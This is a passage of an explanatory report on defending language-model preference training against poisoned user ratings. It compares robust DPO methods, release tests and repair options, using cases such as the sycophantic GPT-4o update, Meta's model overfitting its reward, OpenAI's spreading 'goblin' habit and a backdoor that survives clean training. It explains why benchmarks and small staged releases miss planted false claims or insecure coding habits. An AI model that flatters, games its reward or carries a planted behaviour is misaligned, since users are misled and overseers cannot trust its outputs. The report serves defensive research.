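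Dr. DPO (Junkang Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives each pair a weight of $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the weight is the probability that the policy implies for the recorded label, so labels that fit badly lose influence. This can suppress scattered errors. But if a pair has 100 false labels and 10 honest ones, a model fitted to them assigns a higher probability to the false answer. At the same temperature, each false label then has a weight of 0.91 and each honest one a weight of 0.09. Yang and colleagues point out that this weighting favours pairs with a low loss, whereas a true worst-case method would emphasise those with a high loss.

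KLDPO (Xu and colleagues, 2025) does emphasise pairs with a high loss. In the same example it would strengthen the honest labels, but on a topic where false labels are in the minority, it would strengthen the false ones. Neither rule distinguishes a false label from a true one that fits equally well.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that allowing the prompts and answers to vary along with the preferences makes training too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, varies only the preferences. If a share $q$ of raters prefers answer A, training assumes that the true share could differ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. It then uses the value in that range that gives the current policy the highest loss. This is equivalent to penalising the policy for being confident about pairs on which raters disagree.

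With 100 false labels, 10 honest ones and $\rho=0.04$, DPO-PRO lowers the target share of preferences for the false answer from 91% to 85%, so the model still learns that answer. When all the labels on a pair agree, $q(1-q)$ is zero and the method is identical to plain DPO, so it gives no extra protection against an attacker who rates a pair that nobody else has rated. Kim and colleagues suggest the option of treating every unanimous label as, say, 99% certain, but this would dampen honest labels just as much. In their tests, which reversed preferences at the same rate on every pair, DPO-PRO tolerated noise better than existing DPO variants.

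### TPO under poisoning

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, prepare for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the preferences. The part that concerns false labels lets an imaginary adversary reverse up to a share $u$ of each label's probability. A reversed label has the loss $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, so the worst case is

$$\ell(m) + u\,\max(m,0)$$

TPO adds a multiple of the margin $m$ to the loss, whereas noise correction subtracts one, so TPO weakens labels that the policy already matches. Plain DPO always rewards a larger margin, but when $u$ is below one half, the TPO loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-u}{u}$, which is 2.2 for $u=0.1$ and 1.4 for $u=0.2$.

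This limit is loose for a language model. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between the two answers, so with $\beta=0.1$ and $u=0.2$, training can still multiply the odds of the preferred answer by $4^{10}$, about a million, before the penalty outweighs the label. A false label still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the limit prevents only the most extreme results.

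For their poisoning experiment, Jian and Yang switched off the parts of TPO that deal with groups and prompts. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and short texts from social media. The model wrote eight continuations of each four-token opening, and a reward model that scored expressions of fear higher than expressions of anger picked the best and worst as a preference pair. They then reversed 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% or 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest difference in reward. They measured how often the trained model favoured the correct answer in clean test pairs.

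All four methods lost accuracy as the share of false labels rose. When labels were flipped at random, Chowdhury and colleagues' correction did best, while TPO generally beat plain DPO and stayed close to Dr. DPO. When the flipped labels were on the clearest comparisons, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high rates. TPO's result is some evidence that limiting the margin helps when many of the clearest comparisons have false labels.

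The comparison has weaknesses, though. The team chose each method's settings using clean labels, which a company under attack might not have. They tried the noise correction only with assumed error rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, which were too low for attacks that reversed up to 40% of the labels. The test was also a forced choice, so it doesn't show what the model would write.

TPO's caution seems to do little harm to accuracy on honest data. In a separate test on clean labels from the same benchmark, a version of TPO with only the preference part picked the right answer about 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.8% for plain DPO and 84.2% for Dr. DPO.

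### Assuming that any label could be false

Corruption-robust offline learning uses a fixed dataset, an unknown part of which may be false, and looks for a policy that does reasonably well under every explanation consistent with the data. Mandal and colleagues (2024) study this approach for human feedback.

Whether a cautious method can learn from a pair of answers depends partly on how many labels the pair has. Suppose at most 100 labels in a dataset are false. If 700 of the 1,000 labels on a pair favour answer A, then between 600 and 800 would favour it if every label were true, so A wins whichever labels are false. But if a pair has only 30 labels and all favour answer B, they could all be false. A cautious method would then learn nothing from the pair and leave the model's answer as it was. This stops an attacker from poisoning an obscure topic, but it also stops 30 specialists from correcting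 an error.

### Scoring a flip before it happens

Yang and colleagues, who had earlier worked out the minimum number of flips for an attack on DPO, use the same theory for defence. In a log-linear policy, a flip shifts a pair's gradient by the fixed vector $\beta\,\Delta\psi$, where $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between the two answers' features, so the company can calculate the size of the shift before training. The score of pair $i$ is

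$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert\Delta\psi_i\rVert$$

Flipping a pair's label reverses the direction of $\Delta\psi_i$ but not its length, so an attacker cannot change the pair's score this way. The score measures how much a flip could matter but does not indicate whether one has happened.

Trim-K sorts the $N$ pairs by score, removes the $K$ highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. $K$ should be at least the number of flips the company wants to withstand. The company rarely knows this number, so it has to guess. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, Trim-K discards more honest feedback.

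Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the $K$ highest-scoring pairs a smaller weight. Among these, the pair with the $j$th highest score has weight $e^{-(K+1-j)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. With $K=100$ and $\tau=41.7$, the weight is 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair, 0.30 for the 51st and 0.98 for the 100th. A lower temperature brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a higher one brings it closer to plain DPO.

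### What the bound guarantees

Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$th highest score. For any set of at most $K$ flips, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of plain DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)} + K s_{(K+1)}}{N}}_{\text{trimming bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

The loss here is an average over pairs, so $N$ appears in the denominators. The trimming bias arises even when no label has been flipped, because trimming discards some pairs and gives the rest slightly more weight. The surviving attack is the most harm $K$ flips can do if all of them remain after trimming, where no score exceeds $s_{(K+1)}$. The guarantee holds for every possible choice of flips, so it also covers an adaptive attacker.

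With $N=10{,}000$, $K=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, no score exceeds $2\beta = 0.2$. The trimming bias is then at most (20 + 20)/10,000 = 0.004, and the surviving attack at most 20/9,900, or about 0.002, for a total of about 0.006. Without any defence, 100 flips shift the gradient by at most 20/10,000 = 0.002, so the guaranteed limit is three times as high with the defence.

Trimming looks better when a few pairs have much higher scores than the rest:

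| Largest possible shift in the gradient | All scores 0.2 | 100 scores of 0.2, the rest 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO under attack | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Trim-K, trimming bias | 0.0040 | 0.0021 |
| Trim-K, surviving attack | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Trim-K, total | 0.0060 | 0.0022 |

Even in the favourable case, the total limit for Trim-K is slightly higher than the limit for plain DPO. It is higher for any set of scores, because the limit on the trimming bias includes the sum of the top $K$ scores divided by $N$, which is the whole limit for plain DPO. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the damage but cannot show that trimming is better than plain DPO. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee does not rank methods or predict which will do best against a particular attack.

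Trimming can still help in practice, because the formula describes the worst case, in which the removed pairs all pull the weights as hard as possible in the same direction. If on average they pull like the rest of the data, the true bias is close to zero, and Trim-K would reduce the largest possible shift in the right-hand column from 0.002 to 0.0001. But a company can't calculate the true bias without the clean labels.

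A further theorem uses the gradient bound to limit how far apart the trained weights can end up, assuming that training stays within a bounded region around the reference model. The limit is the gradient bound divided by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly training pulls shifted weights back. With $\beta=0.1$ and 384 features, the curvature in the flattest direction is at most 0.000026, so the limit is at least 0.006/0.000026, or about 230. Weights that far apart could favour opposite answers on almost any question, so the theorem guarantees very little about the finished model.

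The team therefore also tested versions that penalise moving the weights away from those of the reference model. In the example, a penalty of strength 0.001 lowers the limit from about 230 to about 6 plus $R$, where $R$ is the radius of the region. $R$ appears in the limit because the penalty also restricts learning from correct labels. Two sets of weights in the region can't be more than $2R$ apart, so the new limit is informative only if $R$ is above about 6.

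### Where trimming helped and where it did not

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset derived from Reddit. A small text encoder turned each prompt and answer into 384 fixed numbers, and training adjusted only the weights on them. The attacker flipped 48,000 labels (30%), and the defender knew this number. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common poisoning is.

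The trained policy was compared with one trained with plain DPO on clean labels, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' probabilities for 100 candidate answers, averaged over 5,000 prompts. Zero means the policies agree, and higher values mean a larger difference, though not necessarily worse answers. WDPO is another worst-case method by Xu and colleagues.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
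|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
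| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the method removes, but an attacker who knew about the defence would have no reason to choose those pairs. The 0.018 that remained in that case is entirely trimming bias, and the team got the same figure by removing 48,000 pairs from clean data. Soft-Trim-K had a smaller bias on clean data, 0.007, but left more of the attack in place.

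The targeted attack pushed training towards a chosen policy, and trimming alone made the result slightly worse. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those with the highest scores, so Trim-K removed 20,232 false labels along with 27,768 honest ones and reduced the share of false labels only from 30% to 25%. The penalty alone cut the difference from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it to 0.118.

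Overall, the methods that restrain training held up against the targeted attack. Noise correction, which strengthens the effect of every label, and Dr. DPO, which gives more weight to labels that already fit the policy, did much worse than plain DPO. But even on honest data, the penalty, WDPO and KLDPO all moved the policy further from the clean result than flipping 30% of labels at random moved plain DPO.

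To check whether the scores matter, the team compared Trim-K with removing the same number of pairs at random, using the penalty in both cases. Trim-K did better under both deliberate attacks, but random removal did slightly better on clean data and with random flips. High-scoring pairs are therefore more useful than average ones for honest training, and a company that trims them gives up some performance for protection it may not need.

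The team then repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. These tests used only two candidate answers per prompt, so their results aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
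| Anthropic-HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Without the penalty, Trim-K did no better than plain DPO on any of the three datasets at any of the four attack sizes tested. With the penalty, it did better than DPO at 20% and 30%, but at 5% the penalty did more damage than the attack. Even 5% is far more than an ordinary user could supply to a large company, so on this evidence a company facing a realistic attack might do better without either defence.

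Choosing $K$ was also difficult. In another test, with 20% of the labels flipped, the team picked the value of $K$ that brought the model closest to the clean policy. A real defender wouldn't have that policy to compare against. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were large enough for the guarantee to apply. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best value was usually zero, which means no trimming.

### From flipped pairs to new records

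None of these experiments tested an attack by an ordinary user, who adds new records. This matters for Trim-K because flipping a pair's label leaves its score unchanged, whereas an attacker who adds pairs can influence the answers and therefore the scores. Several low-scoring pairs could together have the same effect as one high-scoring pair, and trimming would leave them in place. The score is also undefined for single ratings, such as those from a thumbs-up button. The strongest published results for an ordinary user's attack came from KTO, which learns from such ratings.

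The scores are also unreliable for detecting narrow attacks. They are highest when the two answers differ most, such as when one is useful and the other is nonsense. Two programs that differ only in one security setting would have nearly identical features, so Trim-K would probably keep a false label that favours the insecure one and remove honest comparisons first.

This is worse when poisoned records are rare. If 200 of a million records are poisoned and $K$ is 200, Trim-K removes 0.02% of the data. Unless the poisoned records have unusually high scores, the expected number of poisoned records removed is 0.04. Raising $K$ to 500,000 would remove about half of them, along with half the dataset.

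A language model's features change as it learns, so scores calculated before training go out of date. Recalculating them would change which pairs the method removes, and the proofs do not cover that. Yang and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies, but these still used frozen text features.

### Testing the methods on a language model

Researchers could close much of this gap by attacking an open language model of at least 7 billion parameters as an ordinary user would. The attackers would write prompts, vote on the model's answers, and add 100 to 1,000 records to about a million honest ones. Their targets should include invented facts and insecure coding habits, on topics with and without honest ratings. The researchers would collect preference pairs for the DPO-based methods, and single ratings for a KTO version of any method that can be adapted.

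To compare these methods, researchers would train the same starting model with plain DPO, noise correction, Dr. DPO, DPO-PRO, TPO and Trim-K, and once more with only a penalty on moving away from the reference model. Trim-K would need scores based on the model's own gradients, recalculated during training, and a comparison run that removes the same number of records at random. The defenders should choose all settings without access to clean labels or the true number of poisoned records. The attackers should know which method they face and get a second attempt after seeing the result.

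The researchers would then ask the trained models ordinary questions and count how often the planted claims and habits appear in the answers. They would also train a model with each method on the honest records alone and have users compare the results, because at realistic levels of poisoning a defence may do more harm than it prevents. If the simple penalty does as well as the more complicated methods, companies could control this trade-off by adjusting how far feedback can move the model.

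## Restricting what feedback can change and testing each update

A company can limit user feedback to decisions where a false rating does less damage, such as choosing between answers that the model has already written. It can also test each new version before release and undo an update that goes wrong. But release tests can miss even a large change in behaviour, and a false claim about a single topic is much harder to find.

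### User signals as a secondary score

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Comparisons by trained annotators supplied the main reward. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions to an answer, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. It found four biases that made these models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

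| Bias | What users do | What the model of their reactions rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skip early clarifying questions and rate the final answer | Long answers instead of clarifying questions |
| Ending bias | Give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common | Flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | Give more positive reactions in some uses, such as romantic role-play or image generation, than in others | The type of conversation, whatever the quality of the answer |
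| Confounding context | Show in earlier messages whether they are satisfied | A good mood earlier in the chat |

Nie and colleagues publish no measurements of these biases, but the ending bias matches Meta's heart experiment, where the model learned to say goodbye too often.

They also cite the failure of their twelfth version, V12. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's answers to the old one's. A reward model trained on users' conversations preferred V12's answers in 70.7% of comparisons, while one trained on internal conversations preferred them in only 43.7%. In a live test, V12 barely changed how many people used the characters, and those who did used them 2.9% less. The team concluded that V12 had overfitted to the reward model, and now treats a gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep their preference for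 a new version below 65%. The paper does not state that V12 was trained directly on predicted reactions, so the failure shows the danger of optimizing too hard for any learned reward and is only indirect evidence against user signals.

Meta kept the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, the scores select the best, and the next version learns to imitate it. This limits what a false rating can do, because the scores can only select an answer that a model has already written. If an answer has probability $p$ and the model writes $k$ candidates, the chance that at least one candidate contains it is

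$$1-(1-p)^k \le kp$$

Suppose the model makes a false claim once in 10,000 answers and writes eight candidates per prompt, from which the one with the highest user score is selected. Even if users always scored the false claim highest, it would appear in at most 0.08% of the selected answers. If each new version copied the selected answers exactly, the rate could reach 0.6% after two rounds and 5% after three, so a company has to watch for growth over several updates. Selecting from the model's own answers gives much less protection against a habit the model already has. An insecure setting that appears in 5% of answers could rise to 34% in one round.

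Meta also removed near-duplicate prompts and allowed no character to supply more than 3% of the conversations. The team wanted balanced data, but removing near-duplicates would also weaken an attack that repeats the same few prompts. Nie and colleagues do not mention a similar limit per user.

A model can still pick up a feature that is excluded from its reward. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating earlier turns in the conversation. A company that ignores ratings but trains on users' conversations therefore still gives users some influence over the model.

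### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a company needs no human judgement of each answer. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, or run tests on generated code. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, can train on such checks. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

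$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the passing programs have an advantage of 1.73 and the failing ones −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Sanderson and colleagues point out that GRPO with a rule-based reward leaves no place to insert poisoned preference labels, as long as the company controls the computers that generate the answers. The protection comes from the rule-based reward, though they attribute it to GRPO. Nie and colleagues also used a form of GRPO, but their reward model was trained on preferences, so false labels could have affected it.

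Automatic checks cover only what someone thought to test. For example, a program that connects to a website without checking its security certificate can pass every test of whether it fetches the right page. Users or vendors who supply the problems, solutions or tests can supply false ones. An attacker may also have already poisoned an earlier training stage.

No program can decide whether a condolence letter has the right tone or which of two poems is better. On a contested political question, a rule would enforce its author's view. A company could use automatic checks for mathematics and code and human judgements for style, but it would still need defences for the human judgements. Replacing those judgements with a language model's ratings would avoid users' false labels but introduce that model's biases.

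### The GPT-4o update

The failed ChatGPT update of April 2025 illustrates the risk of giving user feedback more influence over a model. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. It believes the main signal had been limiting flattery until the thumbs ratings and the update's other changes weakened that signal's influence.

For example, suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but three points lower on user feedback. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user feedback 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.2 points. If the main signal has a weight of 70% and user feedback 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

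The update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Test on a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
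| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some found it slightly off |

The experts were mostly concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related issues, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the update.

The test on users was also a poor check on the new training signal, because it relied partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should score well on those ratings whether or not its answers have improved. To check the effects of feedback, a company needs a measure that does not depend on the same kind of feedback.

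OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the rollout and decided by Sunday 27 April that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, the company quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user metrics look good. The company promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

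The company did not mention an attacker in its accounts of the fault, which was discovered within days because it affected conversations on every subject. The new rules make a repeat less likely, but if an attacker targeted a single company, a tester who chats with the model for a few hours would be unlikely to ask about it.

### A smaller change that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much narrower change. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. No evaluation had failed. OpenAI noticed the increase because users complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in their investigation.

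OpenAI found the cause of ChatGPT's goblin mentions only after it had released GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it tended to give higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many as other responses. The company identified the reward by comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words and checking which reward signal gave higher scores to the answers that had them.

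During training, the habit of mentioning goblins also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded habit further when it reuses the model's own answers as examples. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and its example answers mentioned goblins many times. GPT-5.5 then mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

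Neither user feedback nor an attacker caused this, but the case shows how a small reward for one habit can affect conversations outside the setting where the company applied it. It also suggests that a planted false claim could go unnoticed for a long time. A plausible false sentence about a little-known company is harder to spot than a goblin in an answer about software, because only someone who knows the facts would see that it is wrong.

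### Why benchmarks miss a planted claim

A general benchmark averages over many subjects. If one question in a 10,000-question benchmark concerns the attacker's target and the model now gets it wrong, the score falls by 0.01 percentage points. With an average score of 80%, the sampling error is about 0.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Most benchmarks contain no question about the target, which is one reason scores can stay stable after poisoning.

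Unreliable labels can also hide larger changes. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair, then tested a reward model before and after training. Its accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A company that wants to detect small changes needs test questions with dependable answers.

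### Comparing one model with another

A more focused test asks the old and new models the same questions on topics that someone might want to manipulate, such as medicines, elections, large companies and security settings in code. A language model could then list the claims that only the new model makes, and staff could check them. If the testers collect 100 answers on each topic, a false claim that appears in 5% of answers would almost certainly turn up at least once. They would miss a claim that appears in 1% of answers more than a third of the time.

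They would also find many harmless differences. If they flag a topic whenever the difference is so large that chance alone would produce it only once in 100 comparisons, about 20 of the 2,000 topics will be false alarms. Others will differ because the new model has learned recent facts or writes in another style. The comparison also can't show which part of the update caused a difference, since companies usually combine several changes in one release.

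A company could measure the effect of user feedback by training a second version of the new model with the same data and settings, but without the latest user ratings. Any consistent difference between the two models would then come from those ratings. This test might have shown OpenAI how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o. It requires another training run, and preferably several, because models trained on identical data with different random seeds also differ slightly. The company needs to know how large those random differences are before it can attribute a difference to the feedback.

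The twins could also help testers who don't know the attacker's topic, because the attack has to appear somewhere in the ratings. Testers could reduce each rated conversation to its basic question, leaving out the user's instructions, and calculate the probability each twin assigns to the approved answer. Suppose the twin trained without the recent ratings assigns a false claim a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other assigns it 30 in 10,000. The calculation would show this thirtyfold increase, whereas 1,000 answers sampled from the second twin would contain the claim only about three times.

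Honest ratings also raise the probability of approved answers, so a large increase doesn't prove an attack. But the method gives the company a list of topics where feedback had the most effect, and reviewers could start with those where a few accounts supplied most of the ratings. The method is a proposal, and none of the companies discussed here has published a test of it.

### Staged release and monitoring

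A staged release gives a new model to a few users before everyone else. Meta typically gave the new and old versions of its character model 10% of traffic each and compared them for a week. A staged release can reveal broad problems and limits the number of people they affect.

Testing a new model on a small share of traffic is unlikely to reveal a planted claim. Suppose a service answers 100 million prompts a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. If one prompt in a million concerns the attacker's topic, the new model gets about one relevant prompt a day. If it repeats the claim in 10% of its answers to those prompts, a user will see the claim about once every ten days, and may believe it. Testing on volunteers carries a further risk, because attackers can volunteer too. If the company trains on the volunteers' ratings, attackers may supply a larger share of them than they would in the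 full service.

Monitoring continues after release. Meta tracks features such as phrases, emoji counts and answer length in preferred and rejected answers, and in the model's output after each training stage. A sudden rise in one of these can reveal an unwanted habit that nobody has thought to test for. When version V12 used too many emojis, Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines and data, and later versions used fewer. Similar software could count mentions of companies and products, but it would have trouble detecting a claim whose wording changes from answer to answer.

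### When a new version appears every few hours

These tests are hard to combine with a five-hour cycle like the one Cursor described, because a one-week trial would last as long as 33 cycles. Automated comparisons can run in every cycle, but they may miss a change that grows slowly. For example, if a test flags an insecure setting only when its rate rises by more than one percentage point between versions, 30 updates that each add half a point would raise the rate by 15 points without being flagged. The company should also compare each version with a fixed version from several weeks earlier.

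One drawback of slowing the cycle is that the model is trained on reactions to earlier versions, which Jackson and colleagues warn would be harder and would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. Similarly, when Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more activity among people who used the characters.

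As a compromise, a company could give frequent updates to a small group and let everyone else use a version that has passed a week of tests. The group would have to be large enough to supply the large batches that Jackson and colleagues report real-time training needs to make progress. The company should choose its members at random, so that attackers can't choose to join. If this arrangement isn't feasible, the company can limit fast training to behaviour that users can judge immediately, such as when to show a suggestion, and leave factual claims and security habits to slower updates.

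### Undoing the damage

When a company finds poisoned ratings, it needs to know which models learned from them. It should record every rating's account, date and text, and every model version that used it. The record must also cover indirect use, because a rating can train a reward model, the reward model can train a policy, and the company may save that policy's answers as examples for the next policy. Those examples remain even if the company deletes the original rating.

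Keeping such records conflicts with protecting users' privacy, because a company that removes account information before training can't later find all the ratings from a suspect account. It could instead replace each account name with a random code, store the key separately, and allow access to the key only for investigations. It would still have to decide how long to keep the key and what to do when a user asks it to delete their data.

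| Repair | Time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | The trained behaviour, if someone removes the instruction |
| Restore an earlier version | About a day at OpenAI | False ratings in the stored data |
| Unlearning | Usually less than a new training run | A suppressed form of the behaviour |
| Retrain without the suspect accounts | A new training run | Ratings from fake accounts that nobody found |

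Changing the system prompt is quick but only hides a problem. To limit GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, then published a command that lets users remove the instruction and restore the behaviour. That matters little for a harmless word, but a planted security hole would need a more reliable repair.

Restoring an earlier version of the model works only if that version is older than the attack. If fake accounts began rating in March and the company finds them in June, the latest clean version may be three months old, and restoring it discards the improvements made since then from honest feedback. The company must also remove the false ratings from its data, or the model will learn the same behaviour again in the next training run.

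The most thorough repair is to return to the last clean version and repeat the later training without feedback from the suspect accounts. This is hard to do exactly when the model is updated every few hours, because after the first poisoned update even honest users were rating a poisoned model's answers. The company can discard those ratings and lose useful feedback, or keep them and accept that some of the attack's influence may remain.

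Unlearning changes the existing model to remove the effect of chosen records, ideally so that it behaves like a model that never saw them. Repeating a test and finding the behaviour gone does not prove that unlearning succeeded. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor from fine-tuning seemed to disappear after clean preference training, but it worked when the team also poisoned the preference data. They conclude that clean training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. The evidence is mixed, because a poisoned reward model could not revive the backdoor after a round of clean DPO. A company could compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the bad records, and check whether a small amount of new poison revives the behaviour more easily in the unlearned model. But a company that has already retrained its model no longer needs the unlearned one, so this comparison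 is mainly useful for testing an unlearning method on small models.

### European law and the NIST taxonomy

The EU's AI Act requires some of these precautions, but only for high-risk systems, which include certain uses in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, systems that keep learning after release must be designed to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, possibly biased outputs influence the input for later operations. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a way for data to change without an attacker, which fits the GPT-4o incident better than it fits poisoning.

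A separate paragraph of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. The text doesn't specify tests or an acceptable failure rate. It is also unclear whether a customer who uses an ordinary rating button dishonestly counts as an unauthorised third party.

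A general chat assistant or code editor is not automatically a high-risk system, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Those standards may eventually give companies more specific instructions.

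*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy with no legal force in the United States, classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI and describes ways to reduce the damage. For generative AI, it lists data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning among the attacks on a system's integrity. It excludes faults that arise without an attacker, so it does not cover the GPT-4o incident, even though poisoned ratings could have a similar effect. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

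A company could therefore use the taxonomy to list the attacks it should consider, and Article 15 to see which kinds of protection a high-risk system needs, but it could not use either text to find out whether its tests work.

### How often would a tester find an unknown target?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor describe their release tests, but in the accounts discussed here they don't report how often those tests would catch a planted behaviour when the testers don't know its topic. Without this figure, a company cannot tell whether a clean result means that its model is safe or that the tests missed a planted behaviour.

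Researchers could use two teams to measure how well poisoned models can be detected. The first would train 200 small models on realistic feedback and poison half of them through ordinary user accounts. The target behaviours should range from insecure coding habits to false claims about obscure companies, and the team should record how often each one appears in answers to ordinary questions. The second team would receive the models in random order, without knowing how many were poisoned or what the attackers wanted.

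The testers would have a fixed amount of time and computing power for each model. They would decide whether it was poisoned and name at most three possible targets, because without that cap they could list hundreds of topics and find the right one by luck. The 100 clean models would show how often the testers raise a false alarm.

One group of testers should get only the new model. Other groups should also get the previous version, a twin trained without recent ratings, or the rating records. The results would show whether a twin helps testers find enough additional attacks to justify its cost, and whether testers can do without the account histories that create a privacy risk. The researchers should repeat the test with a five-hour limit, since some companies may have no more time than that before the next release.

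Testing only a few models gives a very uncertain estimate of the detection rate. If testers find 10 of 20 planted behaviours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they find 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.
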